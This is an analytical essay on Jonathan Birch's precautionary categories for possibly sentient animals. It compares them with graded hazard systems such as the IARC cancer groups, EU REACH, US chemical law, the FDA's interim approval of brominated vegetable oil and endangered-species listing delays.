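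The Shellfish Association of Great Britain expects Defra's guidance to rule out boiling, freezing or chilling conscious animals, and to accept stunning, spiking and splitting. It also expects the guidance to cover only larger crustaceans killed on land, which would leave out prawns and shrimps. The governments were still working on guidance when Hedges, a member of the Welsh Parliament, wrote about the Welsh Government's statement that boiling is unacceptable. He welcomed the wider review of decapod welfare but argued that it should not delay action on boiling, because he thinks the science and the law on it are already clear.

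Ministers have therefore taken a position on boiling but have not finished advising cooks on alternatives. Public opinion does not seem to be the obstacle. Restaurant Online reports a YouGov poll in which almost 80 per cent of people thought it unacceptable to boil crabs and lobsters alive if they experience pain. Because that judgement is conditional on the animals feeling pain, the poll shows wide support for the duty to avoid gratuitous suffering, but not for any particular way of applying it when sentience is uncertain.

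Killing is only a small part of what people do to these animals. *Dimensional welfare beyond pain* argues that statutory protection for sentience candidates should cover more than pain, so a lobster would be owed more than a good rule on slaughter.

### What the argument leaves out

Birch's second principle applies only to sentience candidates, and the reasoning behind it doesn't easily extend to investigation priorities. The negligent cook ignored evidence that he could have looked up. A snail farmer can't be negligent in that way if the relevant experiments haven't been done.

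When Birch sets out the two categories, he asks only for urgent research on animals that are investigation priorities, because he thinks precautions designed without evidence would be guesswork. On its own, this would let a company keep treating these animals as it likes while scientists investigate.

Birch's proposals about particular cases go further. He would require a licence from any company that tries to farm sentience candidates or investigation priorities that no welfare regulations cover. To get one, the company would have to sign up to a code of good practice on animal welfare and pay for any research needed to write it. Birch offers this for a citizens' panel to debate, and doesn't present it as following from his principles.

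There is a reasonable argument for it that he could have made explicit. A company that plans to raise billions of larvae is not to blame for how little entomologists currently know, but it chooses to expand before anyone has done the experiments, and it profits from doing so. If the larvae later turned out to be sentient, the company could not say that it had no way to find out, because it could have paid for the research first. On this view, remaining ignorant can be negligent when you are creating the risk and could afford to investigate it. This also explains why the company, rather than the public, should pay.

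The argument is weaker where no single company creates the risk. Gardeners kill slugs, and farm machinery and pesticides may harm nematodes, but it would be absurd to charge a gardener for slug research. Governments would have to fund the studies in these cases. Birch's licensing proposal covers only farming, so it would not protect a tarantula in a pet shop.

### The insect farm

An insect farm can hold animals from both categories. Black soldier fly farms sell larvae, which are investigation priorities, and keep adult insects, which are sentience candidates, for breeding. The adults can starve or dehydrate if farmers give them no food or water, and larvae that gather too densely in their feed can die from the heat they generate. A farmer could prevent these deaths without knowing whether flies or larvae feel anything.

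Research can also improve slaughter while that question is open. *Grinding as a slaughter method for farmed black soldier fly* (Barrett, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) recommends how to grind larvae so that they die instantly, while acknowledging that there is no scientific consensus on whether insects are sentient. If death is instantaneous, a larva has no time to suffer from it, whatever it can feel.

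This suggests that Birch is too pessimistic about precautions for poorly studied animals. People designing a precaution often need to know what injures or kills the animal and how quickly, and they can learn this without any evidence of sentience. They need to know more about its experience when a condition is not obviously harmful. Black soldier fly larvae, for example, gather naturally, so it isn't clear at what density crowding would become unpleasant for them, if it ever would. In *Best practice for farmed insect welfare*, Browning and Veit (2025) use black soldier flies to show how researchers might assess insect welfare and turn the results into guidelines. They stress that the field urgently needs scientifically validated indicators of insect welfare.

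A licence would also let regulators examine new techniques before farms adopt them. Researchers have genetically modified black soldier fly larvae to grow nearly 300 per cent heavier than normal, and nobody knows how this affects their welfare. *Challenges in farmed insect welfare* compares this with broiler chickens, which developed painful skeletal disorders after breeders selected them for rapid growth. Asking for a welfare study at the start is much easier than changing the breed once an industry depends on it.

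Industry codes are still at an early stage. In *Insect welfare matters and the UK can lead the world*, a 2024 opinion piece for Food Manufacture, Birch recalled an industry leader once telling him that insects were more like plants or fungi than animals. The major companies now claim high welfare standards, he wrote, but each processes insects in its own way, so consumers can't be sure the claims are true without an agreed industry-wide code.

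The Royal Entomological Society and the UK Edible Insects Association have since begun developing such codes for the three species currently authorised for use in the UK: house crickets, yellow mealworms and black soldier flies. They discussed drafts with farmers, scientists, vets and welfare organisations at a meeting in London, and plan further consultation. The codes are meant to be practical, voluntary, and adaptable as knowledge improves. A company that ignored them would risk its reputation, whereas Birch's scheme would require companies to sign up to a code before they could get a licence.

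Making a code compulsory would help only if the code is demanding enough, and experience with crustaceans gives some reason to worry that it won't be. The Shellfish Association of Great Britain urges its industry to follow recently created codes of practice, which industry, government representatives and charities helped to write. But IFLScience's *Boiling, freezing and pulling apart still legal for live lobsters* describes recent crustacean codes as inconsistent with the 2021 review, which advised against live boiling without stunning, transport in icy water and selling live animals to untrained people. The campaign group Crustacean Compassion called the codes a missed opportunity. A campaign group would probably find most industry codes too weak, but these codes can be compared with published scientific advice. An insect code needs an independent body to make that comparison and to refuse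 approval if the code falls short.

Research paid for by producers raises a similar problem. A company could fund studies of growth and mortality, which help it make money, and avoid asking whether larvae learn to stay away from places where they were hurt. It might also hold back in the hope that a competitor would pay for results everyone could use. Birch's proposal doesn't specify who would choose the questions. A levy on all licensed farms would deal with both difficulties if it went into a fund controlled by independent scientists who had the right to publish their findings.

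### Whether the distinction still matters

Birch's proposals don't give more protection to every candidate than to every investigation priority.

| Being | Category | What Birch proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | Sentience candidates | Ban farming them |
| Crabs and lobsters | Sentience candidates | Ban boiling them without prior stunning |
| Human fetuses from the second trimester | Sentience candidates | Consider pain relief whenever surgeons operate on them for therapeutic reasons |
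| Adult insects on farms | Sentience candidates | A licence, a welfare code and, where necessary, research that the company funds |
| Insect larvae on farms | Investigation priorities | The same as for adult insects |
| Language models | Investigation priorities | A licence and a code for companies whose work creates even a small risk of producing a sentience candidate |
| Dust mites, if new evidence made them candidates | Sentience candidates | Possibly nothing |

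A company that wants to start an insect farm needs the same licence whether it will kill adults or larvae. The categories matter more when a government wants to ban a practice. Every ban in the table concerns sentience candidates, and Birch's reason for banning cruel slaughter depends explicitly on candidature. This division is sensible because a government that bans a practice should be able to show why it may cause suffering and why the alternative is better, and the evidence on a candidate is supposed to show this. A government needs less evidence to make a company investigate before expanding.

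The categories also change what a government has to explain. If it lets people boil crabs, which are sentience candidates, it should say why no alternative is proportionate. Larvae are investigation priorities, so a government that allows people to farm them should say who is studying them and what precautions are already possible. If sentience candidates were the only category, an official could treat the larvae's failure to qualify as a reason to do nothing, and if investigation priorities were the only category, she could answer every complaint about crabs by commissioning another study.

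Some people would do less for investigation priorities than Birch would, and could hold that we owe these animals only research. Birch's own remarks about guesswork can be read this way if one sets aside his licensing proposal. The best argument for this view is that well-meant precautions can fail. Chilling a lobster looks kind but leaves it responsive, and a law requiring chilling would have given cooks false confidence. Pali-Schöll and colleagues cite evidence that fast freezing may be better than boiling for mealworms, but this may not hold for other species or growth stages.

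This is a good reason not to require an untested slaughter method, but a poor one for withholding water from breeding flies or letting larvae overheat, since it is hard to see how preventing those deaths could make the animals worse off. Under a research-only policy, companies would also lose nothing if the research were slow, and the industry would keep growing in the meantime.

R. H. Bradshaw has suggested going further and assuming that all animals are sentient, with or without evidence, because overlooking suffering is so much worse than seeing it where there is none. Browning and Birch think this may be less extreme than it sounds if it applies only to policy. Officials would start by asking what might harm an animal if it were sentient and which precautions would be feasible and proportionate. Evidence would help them design precautions, but they would not need it to start considering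 them.

Bradshaw's approach and Birch's would probably lead to similar rules for farmed larvae, because a regulator who assumed larvae were sentient would still have to commission research on crowding. The approaches would differ more for bivalves, which Birch leaves out of both categories. An oyster farmer would have to consider the oysters' welfare under Bradshaw's approach but not under Birch's.

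Austrian law already does part of what Bradshaw wants. As Pali-Schöll and colleagues explain, the country's rules on keeping animals cover only vertebrates, cephalopods and decapods, but its bans on cruelty and on killing without a justifying reason cover all invertebrates. Anyone who kills an insect must also avoid causing it unnecessary pain. These rules protect a fly without requiring proof that it is sentient. The law also forbids unnecessary "harm", which means making an animal's condition worse regardless of what it feels, so tearing off a fly's wing counts. But the Austrian health ministry left animal protection out of its guideline on insects bred for food. Pali-Schöll and colleagues would go further than Austria or Birch, since they want the welfare questions satisfactorily resolved before anyone establishes intensive insect farming.

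Adenitire objects to the consensus from which Birch derives the duties. Birch treats some academic views that deny animals any moral status as serious positions, and Adenitire worries that this lowers the standard of protection even further. The duty to avoid gratuitous suffering shows the effect of this compromise, because it permits a great deal of suffering in any activity defensible on at least one reasonable outlook. Adenitire thinks a standard based on rights would protect animals more robustly, though he concedes that governments are less likely to adopt it.

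Pepper (2026), in *In Defence of Robust Rights for All Sentient Creatures*, raises a similar objection about insects. Birch holds that insects have no right against harm that is necessary for human or animal health or for agricultural benefits. Strong individual rights would presumably rule out most insect farming, however good the code of practice. De Souza Valente (2025), in *Rethinking Sentience*, argues more broadly that existing animal law remains centred on human interests even where it recognises sentience.

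Rights would make the most difference to animals already accepted as sentient. A theory that gives rights to sentient creatures does not by itself settle what we owe to a mealworm, whose sentience is in doubt. Its supporters could give larvae full rights on the mere possibility of sentience, but they would then have to explain why plants don't qualify too. If they waited for better evidence, they would need an interim rule for existing farms, such as a licence tied to research and a welfare code.

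## Graded hazard categories in cancer and chemical regulation

Health agencies have sorted unproven dangers into categories for about half a century. The best-known scheme belongs to the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization. IARC brings together outside experts to judge whether an "agent" (a chemical, an infection, a job or a habit, for example) can cause cancer in people. The numbers below come from the July 2026 version of IARC's online database.

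| Group | Meaning | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | 135 |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic to humans | 98 |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic to humans | 329 |
| 3 | Not classifiable as to its carcinogenicity to humans | 498 |

Before IARC had these groups, twelve scientists assessed 19 chemicals for its first volume in 1972. They reported no evidence that lead salts cause cancer in people but did not explain how they had reached that conclusion, according to Saracci and Schubauer-Berigan in *Evolution of the IARC Monographs Preamble from early investigations and reviews*. IARC adopted standard terms for the strength of evidence in 1978 and the groups in 1979. Birch's categories are still at the stage of IARC's first volume, because there is no agreed rule for assigning a category based on a set of experiments.

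### Hazard and risk

IARC assigns an agent to a group based on the strength of the evidence that it causes cancer, not on how many cancers it causes. IARC's *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (2025) distinguishes a hazard, which is an agent capable of causing cancer, from a risk, which is the probability of cancer at a given level of exposure. Tobacco smoke and solar radiation are both in Group 1, but that doesn't mean an hour in the sun is as dangerous as a packet of cigarettes. IARC (2018) points out that a hazard few people encounter can still do a lot of harm if their exposure is very high, as it may be for firefighters at work.

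Under the rules in IARC (2019), which still apply, "probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning. "Probably" only indicates stronger evidence than "possibly". The programme's title referred to "carcinogenic risks" until 2019, which encouraged confusion between hazard and risk. Samet, Chiu and colleagues (2019), in *The IARC Monographs*, say the programme had always assessed hazards and that IARC changed the word to make this clear.

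Calling a crab a sentience candidate is likewise a claim about the evidence that it is sentient. It doesn't mean a crab suffers more than an insect larva, or that boiling crabs causes more suffering than farming larvae. But Birch also requires enough evidence to identify welfare risks, so classifying an animal as a sentience candidate depends on some of the information that cancer agencies leave to a later risk assessment.

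### How the evidence combines

IARC's experts grade three kinds of evidence separately. Evidence from studies of people is "sufficient" if it shows an association with cancer and the experts can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. It is "limited" if a causal explanation is credible but the experts can't rule out chance, bias or confounding. Animal evidence is usually sufficient if the agent causes tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. Mechanistic evidence concerns how an agent might cause cancer, for example by damaging DNA or suppressing the immune system, and is "strong" if different kinds of experiment give consistent results.

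| Studies of people | Studies of animals | Mechanistic evidence | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any | Any | 1 |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | 1 |
| Limited | Sufficient | Anything weaker than the row above | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | 2A |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | 2B |
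| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong only in other experimental systems, limited or inadequate | 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong | 2B |
| Any other combination | | | 3 |

Below Group 1, an agent's IARC classification depends mostly on how many of three kinds of evidence there are: limited evidence of cancer in people, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong mechanistic evidence. One kind normally puts the agent in Group 2B, and two put it in Group 2A if at least one involves exposed people or human cells.

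Birch's team also counted the criteria met when it reviewed octopuses and crabs, but it gave every criterion the same weight. Under IARC's rules, good studies of people are enough to decide how an agent is classified. A negative finding can also cancel a positive one. For example, experts disregard tumours in rats if the agent causes them through a mechanism that clearly does not operate in people. A similar rule would let the nematode's apparent lack of an integrative brain region count against it.

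IARC also lets experts put a barely studied agent in Group 2A if there is strong evidence that it belongs to the same mechanistic class as a known or probable carcinogen. Birch generalises in much the same way when he counts spiny lobsters as sentience candidates based on research on crabs. But IARC requires evidence that the agents work alike, which shared ancestry can't establish.

The experts who review agents for IARC have often published research on them, so IARC has someone unconnected with a study write or check the summary of it. People with conflicts of interest may contribute specialist knowledge but take no part in the evaluation. A sentience panel would need similar rules. So few people study pain in crustaceans that the panel would lack expertise without Robert Elwood or his collaborators, but including them would mean judging its own members' experiments.

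### Aspartame

IARC evaluated the sweetener aspartame for the first time in 2023. It found limited evidence that aspartame causes a type of liver cancer in people, and the animal and mechanistic evidence was also limited (IARC, 2023). The evidence from people alone put aspartame in Group 2B, because animal evidence counts towards the classification only when it is sufficient, and mechanistic evidence only when it is strong.

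Aspartame would have gone into Group 2A if the animal studies had counted as sufficient evidence, and into Group 3 if the experts had judged the liver cancer studies inadequate instead of limited. The classification therefore depended on whether a causal explanation of those studies was credible, a question much like whether an animal's sentience is a realistic possibility.

Aspartame is classified as a possible carcinogen, but a separate committee on food additives assessed the risk and saw no reason to change the acceptable daily intake of up to 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For a 70-kilogram adult, the limit is 2,800 milligrams a day. A can of diet soda contains 200 to 300 milligrams, so it would take more than 9 to 14 cans a day to exceed the limit (Food Safety Magazine, *WHO Confirms Aspartame as Possible Carcinogen but Acceptable Daily Intake Remains Unchanged*).

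IARC says that identifying a hazard should trigger some action, which may be only a risk assessment, and it leaves regulation to governments. Birch proposes a similar division of labour, except that he wants citizens to decide what is acceptable.

### Group 3 and the missing Group 4

Group 3 is the largest group and the easiest to misread. IARC warns that placing an agent there does not mean it is safe, and often means there are large gaps in research. When UICC, an international union of cancer organisations, reported on aspartame, it called the group "not classifiable as carcinogenic". That sounds like a finding that these agents do not cause cancer, whereas the official wording leaves the question open.

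The group also mixes agents that have barely been tested with some that have produced contradictory results and others that showed little sign of causing cancer in thorough tests. IARC once had a Group 4 for agents that were "probably not carcinogenic". An archived IARC list covering the first 117 volumes shows only one agent in Group 4, caprolactam, which manufacturers use to make nylon.

Even caprolactam had a mixed record. Animal studies suggested that it did not cause cancer, but nobody had studied cancer in people exposed to it. According to IPCS INCHEM, a chemical safety database, it had damaged chromosomes in human blood cells and caused mutations in fruit flies. The old definition of Group 4, which GreenFacts reproduces, required consistent and strong support from a broad range of other data when an agent lacked adequate human studies.

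IARC's current rules have no Group 4. Experts put a well-tested agent with no sign of carcinogenic activity in Group 3, and may add a sentence noting the lack of activity. Smith and Perfetti (2019), in *An approximated one-quarter of IARC Group 3 (unclassifiable) chemicals fit more appropriately*, estimated from a random sample that about a quarter of Group 3 chemicals belonged in Group 4. If that estimate is still roughly right, more than a hundred agents that look harmless are in the same group as agents nobody has properly tested.

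IARC has a reason to be slow to clear anything. It states in its rules that a very small risk remains possible even when several excellent studies of people find no association. But the extra sentence is a good idea, and Birch could add one for beings in neither of his categories. Otherwise, an official could easily assume that oysters, like brain-dead patients, are in neither category because they feel nothing.

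### What IARC reviews next

About every five years, IARC asks an advisory group which agents it should evaluate next, and anyone may nominate one. In March 2024, 28 scientists from 22 countries considered more than 200 nominations for the years 2025 to 2029 and sorted them into high, medium and no priority. Berrington de González, Masten and colleagues explain in *Advisory Group recommendations on priorities for the IARC Monographs* (2024) that an agent needed evidence of current human exposure and enough research to support a new or updated evaluation.

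The exposure requirement resembles Birch's requirement that human activity affect an investigation priority, but the research requirement is almost the reverse of his. The group gave high priority to obesity, hair-straightening products and sleep disruption, which had enough research to be worth reviewing. It gave no priority to microplastics or the sweetener sucralose, because the existing evidence did not seem to support a first classification. Microplastics fit Birch's investigation priorities better than anything on the high-priority list.

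The priority list determines what IARC reviews. All nine agents it evaluated at its November 2025, March 2026 and June 2026 meetings had high priority in 2024. But the list does nothing to produce missing evidence. The programme makes no formal research recommendations. Mary Schubauer-Berigan, a programme official, said that the aspartame findings underscored the need for more research, but nobody is required to do it. A sentience agency modelled on IARC would regularly reassess well-studied animals such as crabs and might never assess less-studied ones such as spiders.

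### The EU's list and its programme for suspects

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, normally requires any company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year to register it and provide safety data.

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) keeps a Candidate List of "substances of very high concern", which include known or presumed carcinogens and chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. They are candidates for a stricter list of substances that companies may not use after a set date without authorisation. In November 2025 ECHA added DBDPE, a flame retardant, which brought the Candidate List to 251 entries.

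Some duties begin as soon as a substance joins the Candidate List. If a product contains more than 0.1 per cent of it by weight, the supplier must tell business customers, and must tell consumers within 45 days if they ask. Despite the name, candidates must meet a fairly demanding standard to be listed. A chemical that regulators only suspect of causing cancer would not normally qualify on that ground.

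Suspect chemicals go through a separate programme called substance evaluation, which is the closest match for Birch's investigation priorities. ECHA lists the substances in a rolling three-year plan, and a national authority evaluates each one. The authority has 12 months to decide whether it needs more information. ECHA can then order the companies that registered the substance to run tests at their own expense, including tests that registration did not require. Once the results arrive, the authority has another 12 months to finish the evaluation.

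ECHA's Board of Appeal has held that the agency can order a test only if there is a potential risk to clarify and a realistic possibility that the results would improve risk management. A comparable rule for insect farms would let a regulator demand a study of whether larvae avoid places where they were hurt, but not a study that wouldn't change any precautions.

Companies have to pay for research during the evaluation, but they can usually keep selling the substance and don't necessarily have to reduce exposure in the meantime. The European Commission planned to propose a revision of REACH by the end of 2025 but missed that date.

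### High-priority chemicals in the United States

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, as Congress amended it in 2016, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) designates a chemical as high-priority if it may present an unreasonable risk because of a potential hazard and a potential route of exposure. The agency may not consider costs at this stage. Designation starts a risk evaluation, which the EPA must finish within three years, or three and a half with an extension. If the agency finds an unreasonable risk, it must propose a rule within one year and issue a final one within two, although it can extend those deadlines. The agency can also order companies to test their chemicals.

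Under the Act, the EPA may designate a chemical as low-priority only if it has enough information to justify it. If the agency still lacks that information after a chance to gather more, it must treat the chemical as high-priority, so a company can't keep a chemical out of evaluation by leaving it unstudied.

A high-priority chemical may already be a confirmed hazard, unlike one of Birch's investigation priorities. In December 2024 the EPA designated vinyl chloride as high priority, long after IARC had put it in Group 1. The EPA still had to decide which uses create an unreasonable risk and what to do about them.

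The plastic softener dibutyl phthalate has been through all three systems. The EU put it on the Candidate List in 2008 because it harms reproduction. The EPA made it a high priority for evaluation in December 2019. Even with an extension, that evaluation was due by mid-2023, but the agency did not finish it until the end of 2025. In June 2026, IARC assessed for the first time whether the chemical causes cancer. Each body was answering a different question, so their different treatment of the chemical does not mean they disagreed.

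Missing a deadline did not take the chemical off the market, and elsewhere substances have spent decades in interim categories. Outsiders can still go to court to enforce a deadline, as environmental groups did when they sued the EPA over late evaluations and obtained a court-approved timetable.

In September 2025 the EPA proposed judging each use of a chemical separately, instead of making a single judgment about the whole chemical as its existing rules require. Birch's approach to precautions is closer to the proposal, since he would restrict particular ways of treating crabs rather than every use of them.

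### What the middle categories do

| Category | Who supplies missing evidence | If it never arrives | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC Groups 2B and 3 | Whoever chooses to do the research | The agent stays in its group | None |
| EU substance evaluation | Companies that registered the substance | National authorities can penalise companies that ignore an order | 12 months to request evidence and 12 to assess it |
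| US high priority | Companies, if the EPA orders tests | The EPA must evaluate the risk anyway | Three to three and a half years |
| Birch's investigation priorities | Public funders, or companies under his licensing proposal | The being remains an investigation priority | None |

Birch's definition of an investigation priority includes no mechanism for getting the research done, so it is closer to IARC's groups than to the two chemicals laws. His licensing proposal would make insect farmers pay for studies, which brings his scheme closer to the EU's model, but there is still no deadline for a decision.

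He could also borrow the American rule about missing evidence and make any animal that people farm or catch an investigation priority unless there was enough evidence to dismiss the possibility of sentience. Oysters and mussels would then be on the list until somebody justified leaving them off. The drawback is that the list would be much longer and might include some animals for which a sentience panel had no useful experiment left to run, whereas the EPA can always finish by deciding whether a risk is unreasonable.

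### Where the comparison fails

Unlike sentience, the fact that something causes cancer can be confirmed. Birch includes the harmfulness of tobacco among the questions that science has conclusively settled. Settling it also took a change in the standard of evidence. In the 1940s Wilhelm Hueper, a leading expert on occupational cancer, held that final proof required reproducing the tumours in animals, and this view became an obstacle to recognising the danger of smoking. According to Saracci and Schubauer-Berigan, the US Surgeon General's report of 1964 and a paper by Austin Bradford Hill the following year accepted that studies of people could establish the cause without reproducing the tumours in animals.

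Researchers could change the standard with some confidence because they could count lung cancers among smokers and non-smokers, but no one can count feelings in crabs. An agent in Group 2B may eventually move to Group 1, whereas Birch has no category for animals whose sentience is confirmed. Waiting for certainty before acting is risky with a suspect chemical, even though researchers may eventually learn whether it causes cancer. With crabs, it could mean never acting, because researchers may never be certain that crabs are sentient.

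Confirmed carcinogens also help researchers choose better markers. Researchers drew up IARC's ten "key characteristics" of carcinogens by looking at what agents already in Group 1 had in common. Because some harmless agents also cause oxidative stress, a kind of chemical damage to cells, IARC treats that characteristic with caution when it appears alone. Sentience researchers would like to assess motivational trade-offs in the same way, but to work out how misleading a nematode's trade-off is, they would need to know whether the nematode feels anything.

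Evidence about cancer also depends less on any one theory than evidence about sentience does. Smokers would still have a higher rate of cancer if researchers abandoned their explanation of how tobacco smoke causes it. When IARC reviewed all its Group 1 agents in 2008 and 2009, it moved only one down, a type of human papillomavirus. A beetle is a sentience candidate because of a theory about what its central complex does, and if that theory failed, there might be little other reason to keep it in the category.

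Chemical regulators can also measure the dose that reaches a person and set a limit in milligrams, while nobody has a unit for a crab's pain. A warning is also more useful when the people who receive it can use it to protect themselves. A shopper who learns that a product contains a substance of very high concern can buy something else, but learning that prawns might be sentient leads her to protect them only if she cares about their welfare.

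## When a call for more research delays protection

Birch created the category of investigation priority to prompt urgent research on animals that people know too little about. The label could also give governments and companies an excuse to do nothing, because an animal can stay in the category as long as nobody studies it. Whiteleg shrimps and insect larvae are investigation priorities, and farmers already raise them in enormous numbers.

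### Why nobody has to decide

Birch thinks governments must reach a decision about precautions for sentience candidates rather than leave the matter open indefinitely, but he sets no such requirement for investigation priorities. This is odd, because he also endorses the philosopher Daniel Steel's norm that scientific uncertainty should never paralyse policy-making, and investigation priorities are among the animals we are most uncertain about. Birch wants governments to revisit their decisions periodically, but they may never have made a decision about an investigation priority.

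A company that farms larvae has little reason to fund the missing studies. If the larvae were found to avoid places where they had been hurt, they might become sentience candidates, and the company could face new rules on slaughter. If they weren't, the company would gain almost nothing, since the law wasn't protecting them anyway. Birch recognises the temptation to prefer not knowing whether the animals can suffer, and his licensing proposal would make companies pay for research. But if a government adopted his categories without the licences, companies would still have an incentive not to fund the studies.

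People can avoid a question without deliberately hiding anything. In his history of research on crustacean pain, Elwood describes a 2001 review by C. M. Sherwin, who noticed that people were reluctant to apply to invertebrates the arguments they accepted for vertebrates. Sherwin suspected they were reluctant because the conclusion would be inconvenient, and he complained that hardly anyone had investigated whether the difference in treatment was justified.

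The lack of research then becomes an argument against reform. Shrimp breeders often cut or crush the eyestalks of breeding females, which changes their hormones and makes them produce more eggs. Birch has heard people in the shellfish industry defend this by saying there is no "proof" that it causes suffering. Classifying these shrimps as an investigation priority could strengthen that defence, because breeders could cite the official classification as confirmation that the evidence is thin.

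Public bodies can also leave the question to one another. In 2015 the European Food Safety Authority wrote that general animal health and welfare rules should apply to insects too. But Pali-Schöll and colleagues point out that the EU's directive on farm animals explicitly excludes invertebrates, and that the authority treated insect welfare as outside the scope of its opinion. EU law requires a safety assessment before companies can sell a new insect food, partly because mealworms can cause allergic reactions, but it doesn't require regulators to consider whether farming harms the mealworms.

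### How fast farming is growing

Birch cites an estimate of 200 to 500 billion farmed shrimps a year. Fishcount's *numbers of farmed decapod crustaceans* gives a more recent estimate of 230 to 780 billion shrimps and prawns slaughtered in 2022, with whiteleg shrimps among the most numerous species. Its estimate for 2017 was 210 to 530 billion, but the newer one includes more data, so weight is a better guide to how fast farming grew. Reported production of all farmed crustaceans rose about 35 per cent in the five years to 2022, from 9.5 to 12.8 million tonnes, while penaeid shrimps remained barely studied.

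The future of insect farming is harder to predict. Birch quotes two critics of the industry, Jeff Sebo and Jason Schukraft, who expected it to grow fiftyfold in a decade. Rethink Priorities projects that farmers will slaughter about 4 trillion more insects a year in 2033 than in 2023, and 230 billion more shrimps. Its range for insects is 1.7 to 13.3 trillion, and some large producers have failed, so the central figure is uncertain.

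Those failures make the objection that research delays protection less pressing for insects than for shrimps, since waiting does less harm if the industry stays small. They also give governments more time to settle the welfare questions before intensive insect farming becomes established, whereas shrimps are already farmed intensively.

### A three-year approval that lasted 54 years

Brominated vegetable oil (BVO) stops citrus flavouring from floating to the top of soft drinks. American manufacturers had used it since the 1920s, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first listed it as generally recognised as safe. The agency withdrew that status in January 1970, after animal tests raised concerns about the heart. An industry association asked to keep using BVO at 15 parts per million, about a tenth of the previous level. The FDA allowed this for three years while researchers did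 longer studies, and in 1974 it extended the approval indefinitely, according to the Federal Register (2024) notice that ended it.

The FDA's *Brominated Vegetable Oil (BVO)* explains that the further studies resolved the concern about the heart. But when the agency reviewed all the evidence in 2014, it found that many of the studies did not clearly establish a safe level for long-term use and some were poorly designed by modern standards. Government scientists then fed BVO to rats for 90 days, at doses closer to what people consume than those in many earlier experiments. Thyroid cells enlarged in males at every dose and in females at the highest dose, and bromine accumulated in the animals' bodies. The FDA could not derive a safe level from these results. It revoked the approval in July 2024 and gave companies until August 2025 to comply.

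The FDA limited the amount of BVO in drinks from the start, but it took more than half a century to settle a matter that it had first expected to settle in three years. Ending the approval was fairly cheap, with a first-year cost that the agency estimated at $6.6 million to $16.6 million. Safe substitutes had long been in use, and the EU and Japan did not permit BVO in drinks.

Many manufacturers had already voluntarily stopped using brominated vegetable oil (BVO). But the FDA agreed with commenters that it remained in cheaper store-brand drinks, so people on low incomes were more likely to consume it. The agency also thought that news of companies dropping BVO might have led shoppers to read labels less carefully.

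Voluntary action on shrimps could have the same weakness. Rethink Priorities' *Estimating The Number Of Shrimp In The UK Retail Market* (2026) calculates that British retailers' published welfare commitments cover about 1.43 billion shrimps a year, more than half of the farmed shrimps in the UK sales it analysed. If the retailers keep these commitments, that is real progress for an animal whose sentience is so poorly studied. But the commitments cover less than 1 per cent of the shrimps farmed worldwide, even on Fishcount's lowest estimate, and shoppers who hear about them may assume the problem is solved.

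The FDA's general rule on interim additives seems like it should prevent such long waits. Under *§ 180.1 General* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, somebody must satisfy the agency within 60 days that adequate studies are under way, unless the agency does them itself. Whoever is responsible must then report progress every January and July. The agency must revoke the approval if nobody does the studies or if they are not "pursued promptly and diligently".

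This rule dates from 1977, and BVO kept its interim approval for another 47 years. One weakness is that it sets a deadline for starting the studies but not for finishing them. Another is that it relies on the agency to decide whether progress has been too slow. Counsel Stack's *Food Additives Permitted in Food or in Contact with Food* still lists two sweeteners, mannitol and saccharin, among the substances with interim approval pending further study.

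### Waiting after the evidence is in

Protection can be delayed for reasons other than missing evidence. Under the US Endangered Species Act, a species gains protection only once the government has listed it as endangered or threatened. Since 1982 the law has allowed two years from petition to final rule. Puckett, Kesler and Greenwald (2016), in *Taxa, petitioning agency, and lawsuits affect time spent awaiting listing*, found that the typical wait was 12.1 years. The World Economic Forum's *Endangered species wait an average of 12 years to get on the list* (2016) reports that waits ranged from six months to 38 years. The island night lizard waited a little over a year and has since recovered, while the prairie fringed orchid waited almost 15 years and is still threatened, though two species can't show that faster listing made the difference.

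These figures cover all the listed species in the study, including those that never spent time on the official candidate list. In American law, a "candidate species" is one that the Fish and Wildlife Service already has enough evidence to propose for protection but has put behind other species. While it waits, it has no protection under the Act. It is therefore more like one of Birch's sentience candidates than an investigation priority, which suggests that promoting an animal from investigation priority to sentience candidate might still leave it waiting for protection. Similarly, Elwood notes that legal recognition of crabs' sentience in Britain has not changed which treatments are lawful.

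A workplan doesn't necessarily clear a backlog either. The Service drew up a plan in 2016, but the Center for Biological Diversity (2022), a campaign group, said that the Service had missed dozens of decisions in every financial year since. The group said that nearly 400 species were still awaiting decisions and that most had waited more than ten years. It was arguing for faster listing, but its claim is consistent with the delays in the 2016 study.

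Puckett and colleagues found that petitions from citizens and larger budgets helped speed up listing. The role of lawsuits is less clear. When someone sued to obtain a proposed rule, the species had already waited about four years longer than species that nobody sued over. This shows that campaigners sued over the longest delays, but we can't tell from it how much time the lawsuits saved.

### Whether acting early would do harm

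One defence of waiting is that well-meant precautions can fail, as chilling does with lobsters. A report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization suggested freezing insects to reduce their suffering, but Birch points out that freezing may be slow, and crabs in home freezers shed limbs and take more than an hour to die. The problem is worse with pesticides, because almost nobody has studied which ones kill insects more humanely, so a regulator who wanted to require a more humane one would have to guess.

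The FDA was able to limit the amount of BVO in drinks before it knew exactly what the additive did. A complete ban in 1970 would have rested on a concern about the heart that later studies resolved, but it would have prevented decades of exposure to something the agency now considers unsafe. Such luck can't justify banning everything that worries people, but it shows that waiting for the right reason can also cause harm.

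Another defence is that pointing out a gap in the evidence attracts people and money to fill it. This happened with BVO, but after the FDA identified the gaps in 2014, it took eight years to publish new results and another two to act on them. The agency and other government scientists did the research, however, so it didn't depend on a company being willing to investigate its own product.

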